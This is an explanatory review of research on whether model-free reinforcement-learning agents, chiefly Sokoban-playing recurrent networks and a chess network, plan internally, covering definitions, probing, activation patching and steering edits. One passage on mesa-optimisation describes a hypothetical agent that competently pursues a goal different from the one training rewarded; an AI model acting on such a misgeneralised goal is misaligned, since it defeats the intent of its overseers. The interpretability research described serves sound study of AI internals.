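# Internal planning in agents trained on procedurally generated environments

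## What would count as planning inside a trained network?

A trained neural network does internal planning if it works out future moves without a planning algorithm built into it. The network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a picture of a game board, into an output, such as a move. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations, and any plan would have to be encoded in them. Researchers have looked for such plans mostly in networks that play games. The best-known cases are the network at the core of the chess program Leela Chess Zero and recurrent networks (which carry memory from one step to the next) that solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agents that DeepMind trained in XLand, a huge collection of simulated games, are another candidate.

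Most of these networks learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes its environment, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent also has a model of the environment, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a planning algorithm, such as tree search, that uses the model. *Model-free* reinforcement learning leaves out both, and nobody explicitly trains the network to build a model. Many textbook definitions of planning require a model, so they would rule out planning in model-free agents before anyone had examined their networks.

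A model-free agent can solve a Sokoban level it has never seen, perhaps by pushing a box away from its target because another box has to get past first. The network may have computed a plan, or it may be applying many learned reactions, each triggered by some pattern on the current board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) raise the same question about chess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Their example is the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to favour from its shape on the board without working out what happens next. Watching the agent play does not settle the question, because two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals.

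### Why varied levels seem to favour planning

Much of the interest in these networks comes from the idea that varied training leads to planning. *Procedural generation* means making training levels or tasks by algorithm, so that an agent rarely sees the same one twice. An agent's *environment distribution* is the set of levels it trains on and how often each one appears. The standard Sokoban training set holds 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. A single level with forty open squares allows about 3.3 million arrangements of four boxes and a player, so storing a reaction for every position is infeasible. Guez, Mirza and colleagues chose generated puzzles for this reason in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), the DeepMind study on which the later Sokoban work builds.

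Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, turned the intuition into a small model. Suppose the environment consists of N different instances, and each needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions). Training has a budget P of "optimisation power", counted in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Some of the budget can go into tuning reactions directly, and that effort spreads over all N instances. The rest can go into building a network that does x bits of optimising of its own whenever it meets an instance. Building it costs f(x) bits once, and it then contributes x bits every time. The total for each instance is

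$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. One more bit of optimising inside the network is worth having as long as its price, f′(x), stays below N. If f(x) were x², for instance, the best x would be N/2, up to the point where f(x) eats the whole budget. So the more varied the environment, the more of the work moves out of training and into the trained network.

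The same paper gives an argument from compression that applies even when the training environments hardly vary. Writing out the route through one long maze turn by turn takes many bits, whereas a general procedure for finding a route through any maze takes few. A training process biased towards simple solutions might therefore produce the general procedure even if it uses only one maze.

All of this is conjecture. Hubinger and colleagues call theirs a toy model with questionable assumptions, and the most doubtful is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. Real levels share structure, so a reaction that works in one will often work in thousands of others, and the effort of tuning it serves all of them at once instead of being split N ways. For example, an agent that keeps its right hand on the wall will reach the exit of any maze without loops. This single reaction works in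 an unlimited number of new mazes and uses no information about what lies ahead. It does waste steps in dead ends, so a reward that penalizes each step would favor a better policy, but that policy could simply consist of more reactions.

There are two other reasons to doubt that training produces planners. Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that residual networks, a very common design, tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits, which is roughly how a collection of heuristics would work. Training also proceeds by small adjustments, each of which has to improve the score or at least not hurt it much. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this may make a planner hard to reach, because a large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score.

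### Three definitions

Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, measuring three properties of an agent instead of defining planning by what goes on inside it. They asked whether a definition should rule out a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. An agent that plans should generalise to new situations, because it can work out an answer on the spot, whereas a fixed function would need to have learned it already. It should need little data, because, intuitively, the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also make good use of extra thinking time, which they tested by starting an episode with steps in which the agent's actions had no effect. Later papers call these *thinking steps*.

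These tests detect symptoms of planning, and the wall-following agent shows their limits. It generalises perfectly, and it might learn its one simple rule from a few mazes. Only the test of extra thinking steps distinguishes it from a planner, because pausing doesn't improve its play. Improvement after a pause is therefore the strongest evidence of planning among these symptoms, but it isn't conclusive. A recurrent network might need several passes just to process a complicated board, and would then play better after a pause without having a plan.

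Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this objection by defining planning in terms of what happens inside the agent. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is close to older definitions. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and one definition from neuroscience describes it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Unlike the usual definition in reinforcement learning, theirs doesn't require an explicit world model. The agent must predict consequences, but it can use any method, so model-free agents can qualify. Leaving the method open also makes evaluation the hardest condition to check, because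 nobody knows beforehand what an evaluation would look like in the activations.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. It defines a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. A plan is *causally represented* if a simple model m can predict it from the network's internal state and if editing that state changes the agent's behaviour to match. Let z_t be the network's current internal state and s_k a hypothetical later state of the environment, such as "the agent stands at the second fork". Prediction requires that m(z_t, s_k) gives, with sufficient accuracy, the action a_k that the agent will take in s_k. Causality requires that this still holds after someone alters z_t, so that the agent does what m predicts from the altered state. Both conditions are needed. A simple model could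 predict every turn of the wall-follower from s_k alone, using the positions of the walls around the agent, but editing z_t would not change the prediction because the model doesn't use z_t.

*Search* requires more than a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several possible plans, whole or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. *Look-ahead* is weaker. It means using information about future moves to choose the present one, possibly along a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead in Leela's network but say they did not test whether it compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported evidence that the same network considers more than one.

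### A maze agent that never compares routes

The definitions disagree about a hypothetical network trained on generated mazes without loops, where exactly one route leads from the agent to the exit. When the network receives a new maze, it marks every dead-end square as blocked, except the exit and the agent's square. This turns some neighbouring squares into dead ends, which it also blocks, and it continues until only one corridor is left. The agent then walks down the corridor, and the network has never represented two routes at the same time.

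This agent plans by the behavioural standard of Guez and colleagues. It solves mazes it never saw, it could plausibly learn such a local rule from few examples, and it benefits from thinking time because a large maze needs many rounds of blocking. The agent also has a causally represented plan. A simple model can read the surviving corridor from the activations, and editing them so that a side passage counts as open and the true corridor as blocked sends the agent up the side passage. It looks ahead, because its turn at the first fork depends on walls far away. But it does not search, because it never has a second plan to reject and assigns no value to the one it has.

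Whether the agent plans under the definition of Bush and colleagues is less clear. It forms a plan and acts on it, so the answer depends on whether it evaluates anything. Blocking a passage because it leads nowhere could count as evaluation by consequences. On a stricter reading it does not, because the network only counts walls around squares and never predicts what would happen to an agent that took a given route. The stricter reading seems closer to the intent of the definition, but the wording allows both. Two research groups can therefore agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it plans.

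Search matters to safety researchers because of what Hubinger and colleagues call *mesa-optimisation*. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the optimising. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. Suppose that an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. Aiming for red things would then score as well as aiming for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and various red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a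 door. The worry is that an agent will remain competent in new surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. The dead-end-blocking agent would not be a mesa-optimiser in this sense, even though it has a plan that one can read and edit. Taufeeque and colleagues use the word more loosely, for AIs that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

### Reading and editing activations

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. To look for the maze agent's route, they would run the agent through a few thousand mazes and record the activations for each square. They would then label each square with the direction in which the agent left it, or "never", and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. For each possible label k, a linear probe multiplies the activations g by a list of weights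 w_k and adds up the results. It predicts the label with the highest total.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might solve the maze by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, relays the warning that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, to see how much of the answer it could get without the network. Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a randomly initialised copy of the chess network, where accuracy was 15%, compared with 92% on the trained network.

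A probe that passes such controls shows that the activations contain the information in readable form. The network may still not use it, since activations can carry by-products that never affect the output. One of the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on their Sokoban network predicted which box the agent would push next, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 74 out of 100. When they edited the activations to change that prediction, the agent's actions changed to match in only about 5% of cases.

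Edits of this kind test the causal half of the definition. The weights w_k define a direction in activation space, and an experimenter can push the activations along it until the probe's output changes from "right" to "left", then watch which way the agent goes. Bush and colleagues compare these edits with random ones of similar size, to distinguish a changed plan from a disturbed network. If the agent reliably follows the edit, that is strong evidence that the network uses this representation. A failed edit is weaker evidence against use, since the edit may have been incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some of their edits failed because they changed a single square while the activations at other squares still held contradictory information.

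*Activation patching* needs no probe. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which in the maze would go as follows:

1. Choose two mazes that differ in one respect, say an original and a copy whose exit lies down a different corridor.
2. Run the network on the copy and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original, but overwrite a small part of its activations with the saved ones, for instance those for a few squares halfway down the original corridor.
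4. Let the computation finish and compare the agent's first turn with the turn it makes when nobody interferes.

If the turn changes, the decision depended on information in those distant squares. Copying in the other direction, from the original maze into the altered one, tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the original choice. The two tests can give different results when two parts of the network each store the route and either one is enough. Spoiling one of them changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, yet restoring either one alone brings the behaviour back.

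*Ablation*, a cruder method, sets part of the network to zero or removes its stored information, and the experimenter measures what gets worse. Patching changes one fact and holds the rest steady, but ablation removes everything the part was carrying, so a drop in performance does not show which piece of information mattered. Setting activations to zero can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, where the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to any plan. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage with that from ablating random components of the same size, and checking whether abilities unrelated to the hypothesis also suffer. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it was, because backup components may compensate when it is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this effect, which in one study made up for about 70% of the loss.

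None of these techniques detects search on its own. An edit that reroutes the agent shows that a plan drives the moves, but not how the network produced that plan. A convincing case for search would need several candidate plans in the activations, some sign of each plan's value, and ideally an edit to one of those values that changes the agent's choice. Patching results also hold only for the kind of input tested, and experimenters pick inputs where planning should matter. For example, Jenner and colleagues kept only chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. Even where a planning mechanism exists, it may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes chess positions in which learned preferences override the network's look-ahead.

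## Do Sokoban agents trained without a model behave as if they plan?

In Sokoban, the player must push every box in a small warehouse onto a target square. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and can push a box if the square beyond it is empty. The player can't pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner can never leave it, and if the corner isn't a target, the level becomes unsolvable. For this reason, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) used the game to test planning in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) proves that on boards of unlimited size, the game is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the board.

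Weber and colleagues also described the program that generates the levels. It starts from a solid block of wall, carves out a room with a random walk, and picks squares for the targets and the player. It then puts the boxes on the targets and plays the game backwards, pulling boxes away. Every level is solvable because reversing the pulls gives a solution. The program scores each position it reaches by multiplying the number of times the player switched between boxes by the total distance of the boxes from their targets, and keeps the position with the highest score. This favours levels where the player has to alternate between boxes.

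Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) used this method to build Boxoban, which they published as *boxoban levels*. Each level is a ten-by-ten grid with walls around the edge. The *unfiltered* set contains levels as the generator produces them. It has 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. An agent that trains for a billion steps, in episodes of at most 120 steps, plays each training level at least nine times on average. Good results on those levels could therefore reflect some memorisation, and the results below come from levels outside the agent's training set.

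The *medium* and *hard* sets contain levels that earlier networks failed to solve, so their difficulty is relative to that family of networks. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network whose memory they reset after every step. It solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept half a million that it failed in all ten attempts. The hard set consists of 3,332 medium-type levels that a stronger network, which kept its memory between steps, also failed ten times.

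An agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off. Each step also carries a small penalty, which Weber and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues give as 0.1. Guez and colleagues give it as 0.01, although they say they follow the earlier scheme. The difference matters for an agent that seems to waste time, because at 0.1, ten wasted steps cancel the reward for placing a box.

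### How the DRC network computes a move

Guez and colleagues trained an agent whose network they call *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent unit. It has a memory and several gates, which control how much of the memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. A ConvLSTM lays such memories out on a grid, in this case with one cell for each square of the board. Each cell stores 32 numbers, and a single update draws on the cell itself and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The update is

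$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot \tanh(u), \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c'),$$

where c is the old memory, c′ the new one, u the candidate information, h the output, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1. If f is near 1 and i near 0 at some square, the memory there survives almost unchanged, so the network could in principle store something about a square for many moves.

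The network called DRC(3,3) chooses a move as follows:

1. An encoder, made of two convolutional layers, turns the picture of the board into a ten-by-ten grid of features, i_t.
2. Three ConvLSTM layers update their memories one after the other. Each reads i_t and the output of the layer below. One pass through the three layers is called a *tick*.
3. The network runs two more ticks on the same picture with the same weights. At each new tick, the bottom layer receives the top layer's output from the tick before.
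4. A small ordinary network reads the whole grid and produces a probability for each move, along with an estimate of future reward.

If s_t stands for all the memories and outputs after move t, and f now stands for one whole tick, then

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

The three layers run three times per move, each time building on the previous result, which makes nine layers of sequential computation. The state s_t then carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation instead of restarting it. In general, DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs them N times (ticks) per move.

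Each layer passes information only to neighbouring squares, so nine layers can carry it at most nine squares, and a winding route may be longer than that. A mechanism called *pool-and-inject* provides a shortcut by taking the mean and maximum of every feature over the whole board after each tick, mixing them, and giving the result to every square at the next tick. Guez and colleagues found that without it the network learned more slowly at first but eventually played just as well.

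The design includes no planning algorithm, no model for simulating moves and no tree of positions. The network could use its repeated ticks to improve a plan gradually, but it could equally use them for other computations that take many steps.

### Comparison with other networks

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with three general-purpose networks: a plain convolutional network (CNN), a deeper one with shortcut connections (ResNet), and an LSTM without a spatial grid. They also trained three networks with some built-in structure for planning. I2A, developed by Weber and colleagues, learns to predict the next image of the game and uses imagined sequences of moves as extra input. ATreeC is structured like a search tree, and VIN imitates value iteration, a classical method that spreads the value of a goal outwards from square to square. The table gives the percentage of unfiltered test levels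 each network solved.

| Network | Planning structure built in | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | no | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | no | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | no | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | yes | 21 | 84 |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | no | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | yes | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | yes | 12 | 56 |

Two years earlier, Weber and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking. I2A solved 85% of levels, and over 90% with longer imagined sequences, while their standard model-free agent, which had only three convolutional layers, solved fewer than 60%. The deeper CNN in the later comparison is also model-free and reached 92%, so the original gap probably had a lot to do with a weak baseline and the training setup. The later comparison may be somewhat unfair to I2A, because Guez and colleagues used a fixed set of levels and did not train I2A's predictive model in advance. Still, the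 table shows that an agent can play Sokoban very well without built-in planning.

The DRC's high solve rate on unfiltered levels is weak evidence that it has learned to plan, because the CNN and the ResNet also solve more than nine in ten of them without any memory between moves. Medium levels separate the networks better. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, after two billion training steps, the DRC solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels and 76.6% of medium ones, compared with 97.9% and 59.4% for the ResNet. The ResNet had more than twice as many weights, so size does not explain the DRC's lead.

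Repeated ticks do not fully explain it either. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once per move. On unfiltered levels, it learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up doing about as well. When they trained both networks on medium levels, DRC(9,1) scored 94% and DRC(3,3) scored 91.5%. Memory from one move to the next seems to matter more. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained similar agents with one tick per move, some with memory between moves and some without. They compared the two kinds at three budgets, giving both about the same amount of computation per move. The agents with memory earned more reward at every budget and needed only two to four layers. At the largest budget, agents without memory still improved with up to 16 layers. This fits the idea that a recurrent agent spreads one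 long computation over several moves.

Guez and colleagues then took agents trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. With seven, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5. In the earlier study, I2A had dropped from 87% to 53%, and the standard agent from 60% to 23%. DRC(3,3)'s small drop is impressive, but an agent that handled boxes more or less one at a time, with good rules for keeping them out of each other's way, might also cope with three extra boxes. Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels, which bears on what the environment contributes to planning.

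Larger boards are a harder test. The last part of the DRC accepts only ten-by-ten grids, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple readouts and left the recurrent core unchanged. The agent then solved 64 of 484 human-made levels that were larger than ten squares in both dimensions. Some of these had three to four times the area of its training levels, with a similar increase in the number of boxes. The researchers also built levels in which the agent has to push boxes through a long zigzag corridor. It solved these up to a size of 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. A fully general method for finding routes should not fail at a particular corridor length, although the improvised readouts may partly explain the failure.

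### The effect of extra thinking time

Thinking steps provide more direct evidence. Guez and colleagues gave five trained networks up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level and tested each network on the same 5,000 medium levels. The DRC networks solved about 5% more levels. An LSTM without a spatial grid did not improve, so memory alone is not enough to benefit from thinking steps. But that LSTM had only one layer and one tick, and may have played too poorly to benefit from them.

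Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect in their own DRC(3,3). With six thinking steps, it solved an extra 4.7% of medium levels, but its success rate declined slightly as the number of steps increased to 16. The agent solved one of the human-made levels with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. The network never had such pauses during training, which may be why long ones impair its performance.

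The levels that benefit from thinking time tend to have long solutions and to make it tempting to put a box on a target early. In one of them, the agent without thinking time pushed one box a square to the right, and when it later moved another box towards its target, it blocked the path of a third. After six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in a different order and solved the level. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the same research, reports a similar pattern across the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. On average, the thinking steps made it place the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner.

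The pause could have helped simply by stopping the agent from making a disastrous push in its first few moves, before its memory had settled. This probably accounts for part of the gain. But even without a pause, the agent took more than six steps on average to place its first box, so in many levels the extra time must have changed what it did later. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is greedy by default and becomes less so when given extra time. Greedy behavior may also be reasonable under their reward scheme, since each step is penalized and solving levels quickly can make up for failing a few more of them.

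DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and a single tick, also improves when given thinking steps, but the levels it solves only after more of these steps do not have longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that its capacity for planning is limited.

The benefit of thinking steps appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it by subtracting the success rate without thinking steps from the rate with eight. Most of the difference arose within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. On hard levels it grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then stayed stable, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. They suspect that the network learned better heuristics for medium levels, including when to take its time, and so gained less from a pause. Success on medium levels meanwhile rose from 48% at 100 million steps to 77% at the end, so most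 of what the agent learned in that period improved it without increasing the benefit of extra time. Bush and colleagues found that plans become readable in a DRC's activations at about the same stage of training as the agent begins to benefit from extra computation.

### Walking in circles before a push

The agent sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing* and counted 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Pacing gives the network more computation before its next push, because it runs three more ticks with every step. A four-step cycle incurs 0.4 points in penalties and delays every later reward, which under their settings lowers the value of those rewards by about 11%. The cycle can still increase the agent's total return if the extra computation prevents a push that would make the level unsolvable.

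Several observations support this explanation. Most cycles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the agent has had the least time to compute. Six thinking steps at the start remove about 75% of these early cycles. The walking itself also apparently contributes little beyond time. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still for N steps just as it was about to begin an N-step cycle, in at least 60% of levels it then made the same moves as it would have made after the cycle. The moves matched for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a whole solution in the unfiltered training set.

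The ResNet almost never goes in cycles. It has no memory, so returning to the same position gives it the same input, and it would tend to repeat the cycle forever. This shows that training can remove cycles when they hurt performance enough, so pacing in the DRC is less likely to be just a flaw that training had no time to correct.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained DRC(3,3) agents that could choose to do nothing. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1 points, and the penalty for doing nothing ranged from 0.1 down to 0.05. An agent that paces to gain time should switch to standing still when that carries a smaller penalty, but it should not waste more steps in total, because every step is still penalized. The agents behaved much like this. As the penalty for doing nothing fell, they stood still more often, while the total number of steps spent standing still or in cycles stayed roughly constant.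 The share of levels they solved fell from 70% to 60%.

Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the cycles deliberate, though some may be accidental. That word may be too strong. In a small test level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. It may simply have started on one route and switched when further computation favored the other. A pause would remove such cycles too, because the network could settle on a route before moving. The experiment in which standing still carried little or no penalty is better evidence that agents can learn to stall, but it used newly trained agents with a different set of actions, so it doesn't show how many of the original cycles were for stalling.

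Either way, pacing can give a DRC more ticks before a difficult push, even though it runs a fixed number of ticks per step. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) observes that, because this number is fixed, agents of this type learn how to think but not when. The agent in *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) can vary its computation within a single step. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly and moves once its move probabilities have almost stopped changing. On Boxoban it solved about twice as many levels as a network with 16 times as many weights and no loops. In the levels it solved, it used more loops when more pushes remained. This agent therefore also used more computation on harder positions, although its designers supplied the rule for when to stop.

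### Could deeper pattern recognition explain the gains?

Guez and colleagues concluded that their networks had learned an algorithm for approximate planning. A reader commenting on *Pacing Outside the Box* raised the common objection that a pause may only help the network process the board. A pause of six thinking steps gives DRC(3,3) another 54 layers of sequential computation. It might use them to work out which squares are dead ends for a box, or which box blocks another, and then react to this better description of the board without working out a sequence of moves.

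Taufeeque and colleagues offer what they consider weak evidence against one version of this idea, that the DRC needs time only because information has to travel across the board. Pool-and-inject already spreads some information quickly, and the ResNet, which takes in a much larger area in a single pass, plays worse. They say they cannot rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute.

They also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. Their version rated a position by the distance from each box to its nearest target. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* examines more positions. The correlation was weak at best, which counts against this kind of search. But the network could still be searching, because a more accurate way of rating positions might let it examine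 far fewer of them.

The DRC plans by the behaviourist standard of Guez and colleagues, because it generalises, learns quickly and uses extra time well. These results are only suggestive under definitions that require a plan inside the network, because either a real plan or better pattern recognition could produce less greedy play after a pause.

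## Is there a plan inside the Sokoban network, and does it drive the moves?

If pausing helps a DRC agent because its network is working out a plan, researchers should be able to read that plan from the network's memory, watch it improve during the pause and redirect the agent by editing the plan. Bush and colleagues tested all three predictions on a DRC(3,3) they had trained for 250 million steps. The agent solves 97.3% of unfiltered Boxoban levels outside its training set. It receives a list of what each square contains rather than a picture, and its board measures eight by eight squares because it has no outer ring of walls.

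They first had to guess what form a plan might take. One candidate was an ordered list of moves. To test it, they trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These probes did only a little better than probes trained on the raw observation, so the network doesn't appear to store such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

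A map of the board worked much better. It gives every square two labels:

- the *agent label* is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square;
- the *box label* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The labels describe what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended. A square's labels can change during the episode. For example, once the agent has pushed a box off a square for the last time, the box label there becomes "never". The box labels form trails of arrows from boxes to targets. They don't show the order in which the agent will push the boxes, but they still fit the definition of a causally represented plan, which requires a simple model to predict what the agent will do in a given later state.

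### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict a square's label from the memory cell at the same position. A 1×1 probe uses only the 32 numbers in that cell and has 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also uses the eight neighbouring cells and has 1,440 weights. They trained separate probes for each of the three layers on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. As a control, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw observation.

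Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a probe that always answered "never" would be right about roughly nine box labels in ten without finding a single push. The researchers therefore used *macro F1*. For a label such as "left", let P be the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and R the share of the true "left" squares that it finds. The F1 score for that label is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

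and macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, so each direction counts as much as "never". Always answering "never" would score about 19%. The table shows the macro F1, in percent, that follows from the scores Bush and colleagues list for each label.

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent label, 1×1 | 80 | 86 | 85 | 23 |
| Agent label, 3×3 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 46 |
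| Box label, 1×1 | 87 | 93 | 87 | 25 |
| Box label, 3×3 | 94 | 95 | 94 | 52 |

The 1×1 control receives only the content of a single square, such as "box" or "empty", so its low score is expected. Adding the neighbouring squares raises the control's score by more than 20 points but raises the scores of the probes on the network's memory by at most eight. Each cell therefore already holds most of the information about its own square's future, which the network must have computed from the rest of the board. That computation may not have been planning, because a network with many learned rules about where boxes usually end up could also store its predictions in these cells.

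The decoded maps usually show connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a mistake such as a missing arrow. The decoded routes for the agent contain more mistakes, mainly where it walks without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network computes the box routes first and then adds the walking needed to carry them out.

### How the plan changes during a pause

To see what happens during thinking steps, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They decoded the map after every tick and compared it with what the agent later did. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels in all three layers.

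This score measures how well the map matches the agent's later behaviour, not how good the plan is. An agent that immediately chose a bad plan and kept to it would score perfectly from the first tick. The rise in the score shows that the map converges on what the agent will do. Evidence that the plan also improves must come from the levels that the agent solves only after a pause.

Bush and colleagues built a set of levels that connects the two. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without a pause, but with a corridor of length 14 it needed three thinking steps to do so. In the examples they show, the decoded route grows backwards from the far end of the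 corridor during the pause. When it reaches the mouth, the plan changes, and the agent pushes the near box out of the way instead. If the pause only gave the network time to recognise nearby objects, it would not obviously need to be longer for a longer corridor.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of improvement in their own DRC(3,3). During thinking steps, the decoded box routes grew longer and agreed better with the agent's later moves. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% when the agent began pacing in a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where it wasn't pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. This fits the idea that the agent paces when its plan is unfinished, though some of the faster improvement may be because the plan started out worse and had more room to improve.

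Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps, for the first 50 million, to test whether copies with more readable plans benefited more from a pause. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved only when given a pause of five thinking steps. Copies with more readable plans gained more levels from the pause. But almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so the two measures could rise together without either causing the other. A more specific result is that the copies whose decoded plans improved most during the pause also tended to gain the most levels.

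### Steering the agent onto a longer route

The second half of the definition requires that editing the plan changes the agent's behaviour. A 1×1 probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k, for each label k. To push a square's label towards k, Bush and colleagues added this list to the 32 numbers in the square's memory cell:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They did this in handcrafted levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short route. In the agent-route levels, the agent could walk by either route to the part of the board that held all the boxes and targets. In the box-route levels, three boxes stood next to targets, and the agent could push the fourth to its target along either route. Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

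In each edit, the researchers added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent had entered that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random edits, which were the same except that the weights came from untrained probes and were scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five probes, with the standard deviation for the random edits in brackets.

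| Layer edited | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 (±32.7) | 56.2 | 31.5 (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 (±36.8) | 72.7 | 30.9 (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 (±37.9) | 80.6 | 4.1 (±5.4) |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and some sets of random weights worked far better than others. This is probably because the levels have only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one tends to send it down the long one. The clearest result is therefore the box-route edit in layer 3, where the trained weights succeeded in 80.6% of cases and random weights almost never did. In layer 1, the trained weights had a much smaller advantage for box routes.

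The "never" weights may also partly represent walls, because the agent never enters a wall and so every wall square in the training data is labelled "never". Adding these weights along the short route might therefore make the network represent that route as blocked, rather than change its plan. Bush and colleagues also ran the edits without this step, adding only the direction at the start of the long route. Success fell for both types of level, but much more for agent routes. The high success rates for agent routes therefore depend heavily on discouraging the short route, and the box-route results are better evidence that the agent follows the arrows themselves.

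In their examples, the researchers put an arrow only at the start of the long route, but the map decoded four steps later shows the whole route. This suggests that the network built the rest of the route around the edit.

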